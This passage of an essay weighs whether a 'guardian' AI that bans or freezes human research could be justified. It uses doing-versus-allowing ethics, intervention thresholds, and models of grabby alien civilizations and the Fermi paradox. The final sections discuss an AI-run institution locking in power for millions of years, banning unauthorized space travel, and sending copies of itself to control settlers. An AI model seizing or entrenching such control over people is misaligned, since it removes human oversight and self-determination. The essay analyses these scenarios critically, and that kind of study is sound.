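Many philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it. A surgeon should not kill one healthy patient to give organs to five others, even though four more people would survive. If harm done and harm allowed counted equally (*w* = 1), it would be hard to explain why. It seems that the healthy patient has a claim not to be used this way and that the other five have no such claim to the patient's organs.

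Ritov and Baron reply with a case in which nobody knows who the victims will be. If a decision maker must either kill five people or let ten die, and all of them come at random from the same population, everyone is safer if the decision maker kills the five, so each person would want that choice. This is a strong argument for approving a vaccine that protects the same people who bear its risks. It is weaker when a laboratory endangers one town to protect the rest of the world, or endangers people alive today to protect their descendants.

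Even if allowing harm is less bad than doing it, a guardian's ban may not count as merely allowing it. Suppose a bystander throws a rope to a drowning man and somebody else cuts it. The person who cuts the rope does more than fail to help. A guardian that closes a laboratory just before it finishes a vaccine acts in much the same way, so someone who accepts the moral distinction could still give the resulting deaths full weight. The distinction applies better when the guardian fails to look for a vaccine that nobody else was going to find. Under guardian-only research, though, even that failure is hard to excuse, because nobody else is free to look.

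A more practical defence of caution is that a ban is easier to reverse than a catastrophe. This can justify a delay even if deaths the AI allows count as much as deaths it causes. Suppose a technology would save 10,000 people a year for 30 years, but would kill a million if it had a hidden flaw. If one year of study would reveal the flaw, waiting that year would lead to 10,000 more deaths if the technology is sound and prevent a million if it is not. The delay is worthwhile if the chance of a flaw is above about 1 percent. If a full freeze stopped the study too, the delay would gain nothing.

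There is also good reason to fear an AI that intervenes whenever it estimates even a slight benefit. Suppose a guardian considers 1,000 forcible interventions, each of which would actually lead to a net loss of 100 lives. If its estimates have a typical error of 100 lives in either direction, about 160 of the interventions will look beneficial, and carrying them out will lead to a net loss of about 16,000 lives. If it acts only when it expects to save at least 200 lives on balance, it will probably carry out just one or two of them. It will also miss about five in six interventions that would have saved a net 100 lives, but forcibly stopping a weapon able to kill millions would still easily meet the threshold.

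This margin restrains the use of force, and closing laboratories around the world is a use of force. A guardian following the rule would need strong evidence before it banned anything, which is nearly the opposite of strong precaution. The rule fits selective permission with research allowed by default. A full freeze could satisfy the rule only if the guardian had strong evidence that new technology as a whole would kill far more people than it saved.

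## Whether a frozen civilization would be exposed to others in space

A full freeze could also leave people helpless against a more advanced civilization from another planet. If other civilizations keep developing and spreading through space, one may eventually reach Earth. People who had stayed on one planet with centuries-old technology could not defend themselves and would have little to bargain with. This is the most speculative objection to a guardian AI, because nobody has found any sign of life beyond Earth.

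### A model of expanding civilizations

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) estimates when such a meeting might happen. It models "grabby" civilizations, which expand at a constant speed, visibly change the regions they control and prevent new advanced life from appearing there. In the model, they die out only if another grabby civilization displaces them.

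The model is meant to explain why humans appeared so early in the history of the universe. Suppose evolution must complete *n* very unlikely steps to produce a civilization. The chance of completing them all within a time *T* is then proportional to *T*^*n*. If *n* is 6, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. Most stars will outlast the Sun, some lasting about 2,000 times as long, so most civilizations should appear long after ours. But if grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, any civilization that finds it empty must have appeared early.

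The model has three parameters:

- The power *n* comes from Earth's history. Earth has a window of about 5.4 billion years for complex life to evolve, and in the model *e* hard steps divide this window into *e* + 1 gaps of equal average length. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, which implies 12.5 steps. About 1.1 billion years of the window remain, which implies 3.9. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as a middle value for *n* and consider 3 to 12 plausible.
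- The rate at which grabby civilizations appear comes from today's date, which the model treats as a typical time for one to start. This would still be valid evidence if a guardian kept people at home, as long as they could otherwise have begun to expand around now.
- The speed of expansion comes from the empty sky. Slow civilizations would be visible from far away long before they arrived, and many would look larger than the Moon. If they travel almost as fast as their own light, hardly anyone sees them coming. Hanson and colleagues conclude that they expand at more than half the speed of light.

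With these estimates, grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe, and each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. So at the model's density of galaxies, neighbours are roughly 400 million to 2.5 billion light years apart. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) reports that an earlier model by S. Jay Olson gives similar distances, on the order of a billion light years.

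If humanity's descendants expanded into space, they would meet another civilization halfway in about 200 million to 2 billion years. If people stayed on Earth, the other civilization would have to cover the whole distance, which would take about twice as long. The next table gives the meeting times for two of the paper's scenarios and approximate arrival times calculated from them.

| Chance that it has happened by then | Meeting, if people expand (*n* = 6, half light speed) | Arrival, if people stay on Earth | Meeting, if people expand (*n* = 12, three-quarters light speed) | Arrival, if people stay on Earth |
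|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19 million years | 38 million | 6 million years | 12 million |
| 25% | 488 million | 1 billion | 188 million | 380 million |
| 75% | 2.2 billion | 4.7 billion | 882 million | 1.8 billion |

### Why people may be alone

There may be no other civilizations to meet. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) examines why people see no sign of anyone else when there are so many stars, a puzzle the physicist Enrico Fermi raised in 1950. People usually estimate the number of civilizations in the galaxy with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, such as the rate at which stars form and the fraction of suitable planets on which life begins. Most use a single best guess for each factor.

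Sandberg and colleagues use an invented example to show why multiplying best guesses is misleading. In it, nine factors multiply to give the chance of a civilization at each star, and each factor could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it contains none is about 4 in 10^44. But if a computer draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty about 21 percent of the time.

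The average number of civilizations is 100 in both calculations. In the second, a few very crowded galaxies raise the average, while many others contain almost no civilizations because several of their factors are low. Similarly, if a galaxy were equally likely to contain 200 civilizations or none, the average would be 100, but there would be a 50 percent chance that it was empty.

The real uncertainty is far wider, mostly because nobody knows how easily life begins. For the rate at which life begins, Sandberg and colleagues use a distribution with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. Their mean estimate is 27 million detectable civilizations in the galaxy, but their median is 0.32.

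| Basis of the estimate | Chance that people are alone in the galaxy | Chance that they are alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Random combinations of published guesses | 30% | 10% |
| The authors' own ranges | 52% | 38% |
| The same ranges, after allowing for the lack of any sign of others | 53% to 99.6% | 39% to 85% |

The low figures in the last row are based only on the failure to detect signals from nearby stars, which is weak evidence because astronomers have searched so little. The high figures are based on the fact that nobody has settled this part of the galaxy, which is much stronger evidence if settlement is feasible.

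Sandberg and colleagues used their judgement to set the width of the distribution for the origin of life, and someone who thought life began easily would get different results. But their median of one origin of life per habitable planet is not pessimistic, and even with the most optimistic published guesses for all the other factors, they find a 32 percent chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

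### Can both papers be right?

The two papers use different evidence. Sandberg and colleagues estimate how many civilizations there should be without considering how early humans appeared, which is Hanson and colleagues' main reason for believing in grabby civilizations. Cook (2022) combines the two approaches in *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* and finds that the answer depends on how people should reason from their own existence, which philosophers dispute.

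One rule, the self-indication assumption, gives more weight to theories on which more observers like us exist. Using it, Cook is almost certain that there will be many grabby civilizations in the part of the universe that people could reach. Under another rule, the self-sampling assumption, people reason as if they were chosen at random from all the observers who actually exist. Using one version of this rule, he is about 85 percent confident that there will be none in that region. He says that Hanson and colleagues implicitly used this version, and he rejects their conclusion even when using it himself.

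The disagreement under the second rule is partly about small, long-lived stars. If their planets cannot support advanced life, humans are not especially early, and there is less reason to believe in grabby civilizations. Cook's calculation favours this possibility. Hanson and colleagues object that the calculation assumes life must develop much as it did on Earth, though it might also do so on ocean-covered planets. Cook accepts that if planets around long-lived stars can support advanced life, grabby civilizations are probably on their way. Astronomers may eventually be able to settle whether they can.

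Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, notes that other researchers have also forcefully challenged the hard-steps theory, and uses a simpler model without it. He calculates that self-copying probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would have filled half the universe by now if about one galaxy in a million had ever launched them. For probes close to the speed of light, one in a billion would be enough. No such probes seem to have transformed this part of the universe, so either launches are extremely rare or people live in a gap the probes have not reached.

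If people live in a gap, the gap might not last. Kipping tentatively suggests that the rest of the universe could fill up soon, though he warns that his model leaves out too much to predict the distant future. He gives no date, and "soon" could mean many millions of years in a model of the whole universe.

Expanding civilizations might also be hard to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that sky surveys are evidence against conspicuous civilizations that fill whole galaxies, but do not rule out machines that spread quietly. Hanson and colleagues agree that if expansion is hard to see, we can no longer infer from the empty sky how fast others expand. Losing that inference affects their estimate of contact times less than one might expect, because slower civilizations in their model are also closer together.

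If quiet alien machines had already reached the solar system, the long time expected before contact would not protect people. But the machines would probably be so far ahead that a few more centuries of human research would make little difference. A freeze could even be safer if the machines attacked only civilizations that were becoming dangerous to them. Nobody has any evidence about how such machines would behave.

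### A few centuries against millions of years

Even if Hanson and colleagues are right, a temporary freeze adds almost no danger. In their faster scenario, the chance of an arrival reaches 1 percent after about 12 million years. If it rises evenly until then, the chance of an arrival during a 200-year freeze like Goertzel's is about 1 in 6 million. The upper limit on the chance of natural extinction over the same 200 years is about 1 in 4,000. For a world that is especially likely under both of his rules, Cook gets a 1 in 20 million chance that even the light of a grabby civilization will reach Earth in the next hundred years.

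A freeze could still do harm if it left people permanently behind. If people delayed expanding by 200 years and then spread at half the speed of light, the border where they eventually met a neighbour would be about 50 light years closer to home. That loss would be negligible for a civilization that might control thousands of galaxies.

People would also be 200 years behind in technology when they met another civilization, but this would matter only if technology were still improving by then. If there is a limit to what anyone can build, and people would otherwise reach it after 10,000 years of research, the freeze would delay this to 10,200 years. They would still reach the limit millions of years before the meeting, and a neighbour that had started much earlier would have no better technology. If there is no limit, a neighbour could be millions of years ahead with or without the freeze.

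None of this helps people under a permanent full freeze, because they would never reach the limit or leave Earth. But they would probably not survive long enough to meet anyone. If the natural extinction rate is at its upper limit, their chance of lasting 12 million years is about one in a million. At the lower rate implied by the largest known natural catastrophes, it is about 8 percent. In the slower scenario, the brightening Sun would also have about a three in four chance of making Earth uninhabitable before anyone arrived. Visitors from space therefore add very little to the case against a permanent freeze.

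### What visitors might do

A civilization powerful enough to reach Earth might not harm anyone. Hanson and colleagues assume that grabby civilizations take over the places they reach, but not that they are cruel. Even the smallest territory in their range of estimates would contain about 10 trillion stars, so its owner would give up almost nothing by leaving the Sun alone. A civilization with slight goodwill might therefore spare a frozen Earth, but a completely indifferent one might destroy it without malice, as people can destroy an ant hill without disliking ants.

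People who had frozen their technology would find it difficult to bargain with other civilizations. Cook's simple models of trade and conflict concern civilizations that each control a large territory, so both sides have something to offer and something to lose from a war. A single planet with old technology could offer its history, art and unusual organisms, but it could not enforce a deal.

Other civilizations might also reduce the loss from a permanent freeze. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom counted every galaxy that people failed to settle as an enormous loss. Cook points out that if others settled those galaxies and shared human values, they might still put them to good use. For someone who cares about how much good the universe contains, whoever creates it, a guardian that kept people at home would then cause a smaller loss. If the others had terrible values, the loss would be greater.

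### A guardian as the defender

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* also treats alien civilizations as one of the few exceptions to its claim that an AI-run institution could stay in power for millions of years. Such an institution could overwhelm any rival on Earth, but an alien civilization might already be stronger at first contact. Finnveden and colleagues think the result would depend on the limits of technology and on whether attack or defence has the advantage in space. If occupied territory can't be conquered, the institution could keep what it has. If invasion is possible, they think the outcome is hard to predict.

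Citing Cook, they say people will probably not even see another civilization for billions of years. They also say that in about 150 billion years, the expansion of space will prevent travel to all but a few dozen of the nearest galaxies. An institution that controlled its own group of galaxies by then would never face an outside rival again.

A guardian that did its own research could prepare for visitors while people's technology stayed frozen. If defence has the advantage, the guardian might be able to protect a single planet. If attack has the advantage, it would probably need the resources of many other stars, and would have to become a grabby civilization itself to get them. Its makers would then have built a machine that spread through the galaxy with weapons nobody else understood, to protect against an enemy that may not exist. For at least the next few million years, a fault in that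 machine would be much more likely to cause disaster than an invasion would.

Selective permission could let people develop their own defences and settle other planets, but a guardian might not want them to leave. Finnveden and colleagues note that a dominant institution may need to prevent unauthorized space travel, because settlers beyond its reach could build a rival power. A guardian that banned settlement for this reason would leave people exposed to visitors, even if it allowed nearly everything else. It could instead send copies of itself with the settlers to protect and control them.
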